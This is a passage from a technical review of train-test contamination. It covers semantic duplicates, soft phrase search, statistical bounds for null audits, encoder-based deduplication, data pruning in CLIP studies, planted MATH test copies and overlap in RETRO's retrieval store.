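| Semantic duplicates, seen half | 85.7–87.5 | 28.0–39.2 | 55.1 |
| Semantic duplicates, unseen half | 86.0–87.9 | 28.4–36.8 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |
| Control benchmark, no fine-tuning | 28.3 | 50.1 | 55.3 |
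| Control benchmark, semantic duplicates | 28.3–29.8 | 49.3–50.7 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The model got better at this particular kind of mystery. It can't have recalled the answers to the unseen mysteries, since it had never trained on them. The team calls this shallow generalisation, meaning a gain that extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. If that is right, dropping the leaked items and rescoring the others, as Oblakov and colleagues did, will not remove all of the inflation.

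The evidence that the gain is limited to the benchmark is weak, though. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scores 28% and random guessing about 24%. A model that can barely do a test may improve considerably at related tasks without its score on that test changing. ZebraLogic's control, ARC-Challenge, is no better, because it consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles.

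Training on similar texts had little effect on MuSR, which the team takes as evidence that duplication matters, not just a shared topic. But the nearest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and none of them resembled a MuSR problem. Training on new mysteries from MuSR's own generator that duplicate no test item would be more informative. I expect those to help nearly as much as the duplicates did, because the seen and unseen halves gained equally. If so, the gain comes from training on the benchmark's distribution, and deleting duplicates of particular items would not prevent it.

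Results on ZebraLogic were less consistent. Exact copies raised accuracy, semantic duplicates mostly had no effect, and the most heavily rewritten ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the rewriting moved the puzzles too far from the originals. The "unseen" half is also misnamed here, because the model's reinforcement-learning data already contained about half of the benchmark.

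On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 7.2 points, about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. They raised accuracy on the control, HumanEval, by 11.7 points. HumanEval also asks for short Python functions, so the model may have become better at writing them, which isn't shallow generalisation by the team's own definition.

**The estimated natural rate.** These models trained on little except duplicates, so the team ran a more realistic experiment as well. About 40% of the sampled matches in MBPP's top 0.1% were duplicates, which works out at 4 duplicates of a given test item per 10,000 training texts. The team took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. It then trained three base models on this mixture and on a clean one. After ten passes through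 the data, accuracy on the unseen mysteries was:

| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

All three differences are statistically significant. But Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Each mystery has two suspects, so 51% is about chance level.

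Calling the rate "natural" is also generous, because it comes from MBPP, whose exercises appear all over the web, while the natural rate the team found for MuSR was zero. The team duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, so one example in twenty was a MuSR-style mystery. In the paper's appendix, the team also reports tens to one hundred duplicates per MBPP item among some 350 million texts. This figure probably counts only the pairs the judge saw. If it covered all duplicates, the true rate would be over a thousand times lower than the experiment's.

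Together, the experiments make it likely that training on reworded test items can raise scores on the rest of a benchmark. They give much less evidence of how much such training contributed to any real model's score.

### Near-matches word by word

Embedding a full pretraining corpus takes a lot of compute, so Spiesberger and colleagues sampled 1% of one. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that covers far more text by looking for smaller differences, such as words swapped for similar ones, added or left out. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches finish in under 0.3 seconds.

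The tool compares a query with a phrase one word at a time. If $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the $i$-th words, the similarity of the two phrases is

$$1 - \log_{\beta}\left(1 + \sum_i \left(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\right)\right)$$

with $\beta = 10{,}000$. The result is close to the lowest of the word similarities, so one badly matched word is enough to sink a phrase. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the formula gives 0.62. Added and missing words lower the score further, but a word like "the" costs very little.

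Yoneda and colleagues tested 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks against this corpus. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its ten-token runs had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact matching had already flagged 338 questions, and the soft search added 36. The team inspected these 36 by hand and accepted 29, classing 18 as "semantic contamination" and 11 as template leakage, in which the corpus has the same problem with different numbers.

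Most of the eighteen are closer to copies than to paraphrases, and several differ from the test question only by a comma or a short word. Some of the template cases are more worrying. One question in the MATH benchmark gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. The corpus has the same question with 139 and 19, followed by the full solution.

A few of the 29 matches seem too loose. The team counts a question about archaeologists and a law on Native American graves as contaminated because a passage about a burial names the same law, though the passage doesn't pose the question. The team also treats similar cases differently. It counts "What is 123 / 8?" as leaked because the corpus discusses 163/4, but doesn't count a question about the greatest common divisor of 25 and 55, even though the corpus works out the greatest common divisor of 30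 and 56. People and language models can both easily disagree about such pairs, so it helps that the team published the whole list.

The soft search raised the number of flagged questions by about a tenth, far less than one might expect from the Olmo 3 results. The two teams used different benchmarks and corpora, and they also looked for different things. Comparing words one by one can't match "U.S." with "United States", let alone a sphere problem in Python with one in C.

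### Reporting a search that found nothing

Suppose an auditor samples 300 pairs at random, judges them and finds no duplicates. This doesn't mean that there are none. If a share $p$ of all pairs are duplicates, the chance that $n$ random pairs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

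For $n = 300$, the bound is about 1%, so the auditor should report "0 of 300, so at most 1% with 95% confidence" rather than "no contamination".

This bound assumes that the judge catches every duplicate. If it catches only a share $r$ of them, it would flag a share $rp$ of all pairs, and the bound rises to about $3/(nr)$. The judge used by Spiesberger and colleagues caught about 70% of the broader CodeForces duplicates. With $r = 0.7$, zero findings in 300 pairs give a bound of 1.4%. An auditor who estimates $r$ from a few dozen pairs should use a cautious, lower value because the estimate is uncertain.

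An upper bound of 1% on the share of duplicates among pairs of test items and training texts can be useless, because every test item could still have a duplicate. Every MBPP item had at least one, but at the estimated rate of 4 in 10,000, an auditor who drew 300 random training texts for one item would find no duplicate 89% of the time. It is better to sample test items than pairs. An auditor can draw 300 test items, judge the nearest 100 training texts for each, and count the items with any duplicate. If no item has one, at most about 1% of the test items have a duplicate that this search would find. For a small benchmark, the auditor can check every item, which eliminates sampling error.

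Sampling more items doesn't help find duplicates that never reach the shortlist. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image datasets, used an encoder called DINO to shortlist possible duplicates. People later labeled 450 pairs from outside that shortlist. A different encoder picked 150 of these, and 26 were duplicates. Two simpler measures, which compare image fingerprints and local pixel patterns, picked the other 300, and none were duplicates. An auditor who relied on the simpler measures alone might have concluded that DINO missed almost nothing.

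A negative report therefore needs to give the number of items or pairs checked, how the auditor selected them, and the judge's measured recall. It should also name the encoder that made the shortlist.

### Auditing an encoder with its own vectors

When the system under test is itself an encoder, its developers already have vectors for all their data, so the easiest audit is to search those. But if the encoder doesn't give similar inputs similar vectors, the search will miss the match. For example, someone could train an encoder on a Russian translation of an English test item, search with vectors that place the two texts far apart, and report that the item is absent from the training data.

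*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that OpenAI first looked for duplicate images by comparing vectors from CLIP, its encoder that learns to match images with their captions. Different objects with similar descriptions, such as two soccer balls, had almost perfect similarity, while some real near-duplicates scored low. OpenAI abandoned this approach and trained a separate detector on pairs of images and altered copies.

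*DataComp* (2023), a testbed for image-text training data, compared CLIP with a dedicated copy-detection model on a public collection of manipulated images. With thresholds set so that 90% of flagged pairs were true copies, the dedicated model found 80% of the copies and CLIP found 2%. The collection contains deliberately difficult alterations, so CLIP would probably do better on ordinary web copies. Still, finding no matches with CLIP is weak evidence that a test set is absent from the training data, since CLIP can miss 98% of copies.

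An encoder's own vectors can be a good choice for other questions. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removes the training images that CLIP places closest to a test set and retrains the model to find out how far performance depends on them. CLIP's own measure of similarity is a sensible choice for that purpose. The study also uses CLIP's vectors to estimate how many test images have near-duplicates in the training data, and that estimate will miss any near-duplicates that CLIP doesn't place close together.

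Searching with the system's own encoder is also useful for a retrieval store, because it finds the entries that the system will look up. An entry that the encoder never retrieves for a test item can't supply the answer, but the system may retrieve it if the developers change the encoder or retrieve more neighbours. They should therefore search the store with an independent encoder as well. *Pixelis* (2026), a system that reasons about images and video, also checks items before they enter the searchable index. It rejects anything that comes from an evaluation source or nearly duplicates evaluation media, using both image fingerprints and encoder vectors. Checking items on entry also covers material added after the first audit.

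*ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which presents an encoder for images and Vietnamese captions, used a separate copy-detection model to compare two test sets with the encoder's training images. It found no near-duplicates in Crossmodal-3600, but found them for 401 of the 558 test images in KTVIC. The encoder had not trained on KTVIC as a dataset, so a score on the full test set would have looked zero-shot even though the encoder had seen 72% of the images or close copies of them. Removing the matches left 157 test images, so the developers added what remained of KTVIC's training split to have enough to test on.

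## Training encoders with and without the overlap

Searching the data can show that test items leaked, but not how much the leak raised the score. The direct way to measure this is to train the same model twice, with and without the overlap, and compare the test scores, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. If the training data differ in nothing else, the model trained without the overlap gives the score the other would have had without the leak.

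### Rescoring a single model

OpenAI considered removing duplicates of test images before it trained CLIP, its image-text encoder. But the developers would have had to know every future test set in advance, and each new one would have meant another expensive training run. Instead, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes, they rescored the finished model, much as Oblakov and colleagues did with their safety classifier. For each of 35 test datasets, they separated the images with a near-duplicate in the training data ("Overlap") from the rest ("Clean"). Their estimate of the inflation was the accuracy on all images minus the accuracy on Clean. If a share $c$ of the images overlap, and the accuracies on the two groups are $a_O$ and $a_C$, the estimate equals

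$$\left[c\,a_O + (1-c)\,a_C\right] - a_C = c\,(a_O - a_C)$$

The overlap was mostly small, with a median of 2.2%, and nine datasets had none. The largest estimated effect on accuracy was 0.6 percentage points, for the bird-species dataset Birdsnap. Its overlap was 12.1%, so CLIP must have been about 5 points more accurate on the overlapping images than on the others. Country211, a dataset for identifying where photographs were taken, had an overlap of 21.5% but an estimated effect of only 0.2 points. The captions of its duplicates often didn't mention the location, so CLIP had seen many of these test images without their answers.

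This method works only if, without the leak, the Overlap images would have been as easy as the Clean ones. On Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, CLIP did about 20 points worse on the Overlap images because many of them were black frames between scenes. OpenAI suspected that subtler differences of this kind affect other datasets and could hide a real gain from the overlap. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the analysis for making this assumption. Xu and colleagues had the same problem with their medical benchmarks. When they compared flagged and unflagged test images, the gap was positive for two models and negative for two others, so little can be concluded from it about the effect of the overlap.

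Rescoring without the overlapping items is good enough when the overlap is tiny. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) reports 15 confirmed overlaps among 25,417 test images for its image-text encoder. Removing them changed the average R@1, the share of queries whose correct match ranks first, by at most 0.02 points. So few images could hardly have changed the average more.

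*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), an early project, tested the effect of overlap by removing it first from the training data and then from the test sets. The training set, JFT-300M, has about 300 million images, and fewer than 50,000 were removed because they duplicated or nearly duplicated test images. Models trained with and without these images showed no drastic difference, and removing the duplicates from the test sets also barely changed the results. This suggests that copies of test images have little effect when they make up less than 0.02% of the training data. It doesn't show what happens when the training data contain many images that merely resemble the test images.

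### Leaked queries in text retrieval

Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022), in *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, ran an early controlled study of leakage in text search. Developers often train search models on MS MARCO, a collection of 367,013 queries with relevant documents, sometimes together with ORCAS, a log of 10 million queries and the results people clicked. They then test the models on much smaller collections from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The team used Robust04, which has 250 topics, and the 2017 and 2018 Common Core tracks, which have 50 each. Many topics recur across the three, leaving 275 distinct topics. Each has a short title, such as "lyme disease", a longer description, and at least eight alternative queries written by expert searchers.

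To find leaks, the team encoded all the training queries with Sentence-BERT, an encoder trained to recognise paraphrases, and retrieved the 100 nearest for each title, description and alternative query. To set a threshold, one person judged 100 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The lowest threshold at which 90% of the flagged pairs were real leaks was 0.91, and 181 of the Robust04 topics had at least one query above it. Two people then checked up to five candidates per topic. They confirmed 721 of the 827 candidates and rejected the rest because they were about something else. After this check, 172 Robust04 topics (69%) still had a near-duplicate, as did 74% and 76% of the topics in the two Common Core tracks.

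The team chose the threshold to avoid false alarms, so it may well have missed leaks with a lower similarity. But most of the overlap comes from ORCAS, and only 53 Robust04 topics (21%) had a candidate in MS MARCO alone. The 69% figure is therefore too high for the standard versions of the search models in this study, which train only on MS MARCO.

**Building the training sets.** Each training query came with one relevant and one non-relevant document. For each test collection, the team built three kinds of training set:

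- With no leakage, every query was a random one from MS MARCO or ORCAS that had not been flagged as a possible leak.
- With query leakage, the set included 500 confirmed near-duplicates of Robust04 topics, or 100 for a Common Core track. Their documents still came from the web pages of MS MARCO and ORCAS.
- With test leakage, the set included the same number of queries from the test itself, along with documents that TREC's assessors had judged. This was meant as an upper bound.

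The team made each kind in eight sizes, from 1,000 to 128,000 query-document pairs, by adding non-leaking queries. With three collections and three kinds, this made 72 training sets. The team trained each of five models five times on every set, using different random seeds. All five models are re-rankers, which score each of the 100 documents returned by a keyword search against the query. They are not encoders that fill a retrieval store with vectors.

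**Scoring.** The main measure was nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a system for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. If $r_i$ is the relevance grade of the document at rank $i$, a common definition is

$$\mathrm{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@10} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@10}}{\mathrm{DCG@10}\text{ of the ideal ranking}}$$

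For a query with one relevant document, the score is 1 if that document comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0 if it is not in the top ten. The table gives the averages over all topics. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the version without leakage.

| Model | Robust04: none | query | test | Core 2017: none | query | test | Core 2018: none | query | test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
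| Duet | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.224† | 0.374 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.285 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| KNRM | 0.194 | 0.214† | 0.309† | 0.316 | 0.343† | 0.330 | 0.201 | 0.256† | 0.238† |
| monoBERT | 0.394 | 0.373† | 0.396 | 0.402 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.364 | 0.380 | 0.366 |
| monoT5 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478† | 0.445 | 0.464 | 0.490† | 0.417 | 0.448 | 0.445 |
| PACRR | 0.382 | 0.364† | 0.391 | 0.406 | 0.403 | 0.413 | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.393 |

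Test leakage raised all fifteen scores, while query leakage raised nine and lowered six. Only five of query leakage's effects were significant. Three were gains, all for KNRM, and two were losses on Robust04.

Fröbe and colleagues suggest that the losses come from the age of the documents. Robust04 consists of articles from 1989 to 1996, while MS MARCO's pages date from 2018. Age can't be the whole explanation, because the training sets without leakage draw on the same web pages. It would have to matter more for the leaked topics, for example because a model learns what a recent page about Lyme disease looks like and then gives a newspaper article from 1990 a lower score. The results for Common Core 2018 fit this idea, since its articles date from 2012 to 2017 and all five models gained.

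Leakage could also change which system looked better. On Robust04, Duet beat KNRM by 0.201 to 0.194 when both were trained without leakage, but KNRM trained with query leakage scored 0.214, which would have put it ahead. Some of the other swaps are too small to matter. For example, on Common Core 2017, monoBERT trained with leakage would have passed PACRR trained without leakage by 0.001.

The effect shrank as the leaked queries became a smaller part of the training data. For Robust04, they made up all of the smallest training set and 0.8% of the largest. In the real data the share is about 0.04% (3,960 candidates among more than 10 million queries), and the team concluded that the effect on real systems is probably small. However, the number of leaked queries stayed fixed while the training sets grew, so the leak could have mattered less either because its share fell or because the model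 had more examples of the task to learn from. The table doesn't show which, because the team picked the best training size for each model by cross-validation, and two scores in the same row may come from training sets of different sizes.

The models also seem to have memorised very little. The team checked where the relevant documents from the leaked training pairs would rank for their queries. For monoT5 on Robust04 with query leakage, the mean rank was 20.13 for models that had trained on those documents and 20.15 for models that had not. The gap between leaked relevant and leaked non-relevant documents did widen for every model, mostly because the non-relevant ones fell in the ranking. Each model saw the training data only once, so these results are weak evidence about search models that train on leaked pairs many times.

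### Removing the nearest images

CLIP attracted attention partly because it did well on test sets built to be out-of-distribution. ImageNet-Sketch, for example, consists of 50,889 drawings of the objects in ImageNet, a training set of 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of such objects. Neither has a training split. Both are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, which include plenty of drawings.

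*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* tests how much CLIP owes to such images. The team used LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and first removed repeated images to leave about 200 million. Using CLIP's own vectors, which can miss copies, it then counted the test images that had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M or in ImageNet's training split:

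| Test set | Images | Near-duplicate in ImageNet | Near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a second validation set) | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints) | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

CLIP did much better on test images that had close neighbours in LAION. Its accuracy on sketches was 35% when the nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38 and up to 69% when there was a duplicate. This could be because common objects are both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. To test whether the similar images helped, the researchers retrained CLIP from scratch with some training images removed. They removed 50, 100 or 150 million images, starting with those most similar to the test set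 (near-pruning) or least similar (far-pruning), or choosing at random for comparison.

Near-pruning lowered accuracy much faster than random removal did. Far-pruning barely lowered it until half of the images were gone. The team also far-pruned against all six test sets at once, and a CLIP trained on the remaining 100 million images averaged 50.7% on them, the same as one trained on all 200 million. This result is useful for understanding which images matter, but the 50.7% is not an ordinary zero-shot score, because the team used the test images to choose the training data.

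Removing 50 million images takes away far more than the overlap, so the main experiment was more selective. For each test image, the team found the highest similarity to any image in ImageNet's training split, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that. This left a collection no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. The team added ImageNet itself to all of these training sets to make the comparison exact.

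| Training data | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without images too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without images too close to ImageNet-R | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without images too close to any of the six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by 5.4 points, of which memorised duplicates can account for at most 1.7. Duplicates make up 3.1% of the test set, so the formula $c(1-a)$ from the section on text matching gives a maximum of $0.031 \times 0.552$, or 1.7 points. Unless CLIP's vectors missed most of the duplicates, the rest of the drop comes from losing images that resembled the test sketches but weren't copies.

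However, CLIP kept most of its accuracy. The model trained on the pruned data scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, while models trained only on ImageNet that reach 68% on ImageNet's validation set typically score about 14%. The team concluded that high similarity to the test images does not explain most of CLIP's performance, but did not claim to have measured out-of-distribution accuracy. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted the closest sketches of dogs but could leave less similar ones, as well as sketches of cats.

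### Removing a whole visual style

Several of the same researchers then removed the drawings altogether in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contain copies of test images, from domain contamination, where the data contain other images in the same style. Their "rendition" domain covers sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures with simplified textures.

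They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted for a class were correct on validation data, which meant discarding many uncertain images. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also used the classifiers to check the earlier pruning, which had deleted every image too close to any of the six test sets. At least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning.

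Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on the natural images alone and on other sets of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which contained many images from the wrong domain. About a tenth of the sample they labelled from DomainNet-Painting, for instance, was natural images. Average accuracy on the cleaned test sets was:

| Training set (57 million images) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
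|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The middle row is the best comparison because its two training sets differ only in the 13 million images the team swapped. Swapping in renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The ratio between the accuracy of the natural-only model and that of a model trained on a random sample was about the same at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap.

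These results limit what the pruning study can support. Its CLIP model kept most of its accuracy on sketches when trained without the sketches nearest to the test set, but it still had millions of other drawings to learn from. The claim in the follow-up's abstract that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is somewhat too strong, because a model trained on photographs still recognised 17.8% of the renditions, and guessing among hundreds of classes would score below 1%. Some of that accuracy may come from drawings the filter missed, since about 5% of the images it accepted as natural in a separate test sample were something else.

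OpenAI had already seen CLIP do poorly on a style of image nearly absent from its training data. CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which was worse than a simple classifier working on raw pixels. OpenAI searched the training data and found almost no images resembling those in MNIST.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, used smaller training sets to control both the style and the objects. They trained CLIP models on photographs of every object class, added drawings in various combinations, and tested the models on sketches of a fixed group of classes. The training sets were all similar in total size.

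| Drawings in the training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes in the benchmark | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes outside the benchmark | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches of the tested classes too | 44.3 |

Training on other kinds of drawing helped even when the data included no sketches, but the model still scored 14 points lower than one trained on sketches of the tested classes. An encoder can therefore gain a lot from training data that shares a benchmark's style and subject matter, even if that data contains no copies of test items.

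Surprisingly, adding sketches in the third row made the model slightly worse at sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that it had learned to expect new sketches to show the same classes as the training sketches. When they replaced those sketches with ones of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose by 8.8 points. A model can therefore score lower after part of an overlap is removed than after all of it is, so a score after partial cleaning, as in the pruning study, is not necessarily an upper bound on the score after complete cleaning.

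### Planting test items at known doses

Removing overlap from web data shows only the effect of the amount that was there. To measure how the effect grows with the amount, researchers add test items to the training data themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did this with the test set of MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained language models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. The copies replaced other text, so models of the same size always trained on the same number of tokens.

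With up to 10 copies, the models solved almost no problems, as they did without a leak. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped close to its maximum, but the models had memorised the text rather than learned mathematics. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy was at most 0.04% (two problems in 5,000) at every number of copies it tested this way.

A single leaked copy made the solutions noticeably more predictable to nearly all the models, well before the leak affected their accuracy. A normal-looking score therefore doesn't prove that a test set was absent from the training data. The team fitted a curve to this measure of predictability and estimated that no amount of training on clean text would match the effect of that copy. That estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from five small models to infinite computing power.

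Two later stages of training reduced the leak's effect. When the team continued training on fresh web text, up to 16 times the usual amount, the heavily contaminated models became worse at predicting the test solutions, while the clean ones improved. Fine-tuning on MATH's own training split helped models that had seen fewer than 10 copies but hurt those that had seen more, apparently because the more contaminated models forgot some of what they had memorised. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports that language models partly forget planted benchmark questions as training continues, but questions planted 144 times still had a significant effect after much more training.

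That experiment planted different questions at different doses in a single training run, which saves a lot of computing, but one group of questions may be easier than another. The effect was significant at the lowest and highest doses but not in between, and the team suspects that differences between the groups explain this. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate model for every dose, but the computing required limited them to small models and to one model for each combination of size and dose.

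**Checking that the leak took hold.** In one study for *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on leaked questions from ARC, the set of science exam questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by 18 points, while accuracy on untouched questions rose by 4. The difference between the two changes isolates the effect of the leak from the general effect of the training:

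$$(-0.18) - (+0.04) = -0.22$$

The team had decided beforehand that the study would count only if this figure was at least +0.05. The model chose the first option on 68% of the leaked questions, so it had apparently learned a position instead of the answers. After one change to the set-up, a new model answered all 100 leaked questions correctly, and 98 when they were reworded. The team did not reword the answer options, so the new model may have memorised those. The team had also promised to stop after the failed study, and acknowledges that readers may discount the later one.

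Without such a check, an experimenter could conclude that a leak is harmless when the model never absorbed it. This concern applies to the retrieval study, where training on the leaked documents barely changed their ranks.

None of these experiments settles how much a leak matters for a large text encoder. The MATH models had to reproduce a solution token by token, and one wrong token could ruin it, which is one reason long solutions were harder to recall. An encoder only has to place a query near the right passage, so it might benefit from a leak too weak for a language model to recite. The MATH models were also too weak to solve reworded problems with or without a leak, but the larger models that Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned on semantic duplicates did improve on some unseen items.

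Results for a given number of copies are just as hard to apply to other models. A hundred copies of the MATH test set make up about 21% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 2% for the largest. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, they would be a tiny fraction of 1%. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but they also lost the advantage sooner when they trained on more fresh text. Today's encoders are larger than these models and many train on far more data, so the two effects oppose each other, and small experiments can't show which is stronger.

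Training noise also makes small leaks hard to detect. In the pruning study, accuracy on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across six training runs whose data differences should have barely affected it. Suppose a leak adds 0.6 points, the largest effect OpenAI estimated for CLIP. With $n$ runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is $0.6\sqrt{2/n}$, so the effect reaches two standard errors only at $n = 8$. Sixteen full training runs are practical for a small encoder but not for most large ones. Comparing one run with another can reveal the effect of a missing visual style, which is more than 20 points, but not the effect of a few hundred leaked test items.

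## Comparing retrieval stores before and after cleaning

Measuring a leak in training data takes at least two training runs, and can take sixteen if the leak is small. Measuring a leak in a retrieval store takes much less compute, because the developers can delete the matching entries and repeat the test with the same encoder and model.

A retrieval store needs its own check even if the encoder's training data is clean, because the search will rank a stored copy of a test question at or near the top whatever the encoder was trained on. One copy is enough for this, whereas the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained needed around 100 copies of the MATH test set before they could reproduce its solutions.

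### Scoring by the amount of overlap

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) presents RETRO, an early language model with a very large retrieval store. RETRO cuts text into chunks of 64 tokens. Before predicting the next chunk, it uses a fixed encoder to find stored chunks similar to the current one, then reads each of them along with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. If the store holds a copy of the test document, the 64 tokens after the matching chunk are the ones RETRO has to predict.

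The store held 1.75 trillion tokens. To limit leakage, the team removed every training document whose 13-gram Jaccard similarity to a test document was 0.8 or higher. For Wikitext103, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, they also deleted the validation and test articles from their copy of Wikipedia.

Both steps dealt with whole documents, so partial copies could remain. For example, a web page might quote half of a 2,000-word article and add 1,000 words of its own. The page and the article would share about 1,000 of some 3,000 distinct 13-grams, a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, so the page would stay in the store.

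The table gives results on Wikitext103 for different stores. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

| Store | Tokens (billions) | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary language model) | – | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 18.97 |
| C4, a filtered web crawl | 174 | 10.23 |
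| 10% of the full collection | 179 | 14.95 |
| Full collection | 1,792 | 3.92 |

Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the 3.92 partly to overlap that their filter missed. A larger store has more useful text, but it is also more likely to contain the test text, because a tenth of the collection would hold only about a tenth of the copies. An improvement in score as the store grows is therefore weak evidence of generalisation.

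To find out how much of RETRO's advantage came from copying, the team grouped the test chunks by overlap. For each chunk $C$ of $m$ tokens, they retrieved the ten nearest chunks in the training data and found the longest run of $s$ tokens that $C$ shared with any of them. They then computed the loss on only those chunks whose overlap was at most $\alpha$:

$$r(C) = \frac{s}{m} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{bpb}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{r(C)\le\alpha} \ell(C)}{\sum_{r(C)\le\alpha} N(C)}$$

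Here $\ell(C)$ is the model's loss on the chunk in bits and $N(C)$ is the chunk's length in bytes, so a lower value is better. RETRO benefited more from overlap than an ordinary language model did, because it can copy from the store. But it still outperformed the ordinary model at $\alpha = 12.5\%$, which leaves only chunks that share at most eight consecutive tokens with their neighbours. The team concluded that leakage explains only a modest fraction of RETRO's gains.

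The eight-token limit can let near-copies through. If someone copies a 64-token chunk and changes every ninth token, the copy differs in only seven places but would pass, because its longest shared run is eight tokens. Better evidence comes from Wikipedia articles that people added or heavily edited in September 2021, months after the team collected its data. RETRO did better than the ordinary model on these too, although an edited article can keep some of its old text.

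Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, challenged the conclusion using a smaller reimplementation of RETRO with 52 billion tokens of data. They sorted individual test tokens, instead of chunks, by how many consecutive tokens ending with each one also appeared in a retrieved chunk. Almost all of the improvement came from tokens with some overlap. When five tokens in a row matched, the average loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no match. For tokens that appeared in no retrieved chunk, retrieval made the predictions slightly worse overall.

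This shows that RETRO can gain a lot from overlaps well below eight tokens, but it is weaker evidence against generalisation. A token counts as overlapping only if the retrieved text contains the correct next token, so any system that makes sensible use of retrieved text will improve on those tokens and lose a little on the rest. If RETRO retrieves an article about a town and copies the mayor's name from it, it is using the store as intended. Short overlaps are therefore a sign of copying, but not necessarily of leaked test text.

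### Filtering what the search returns

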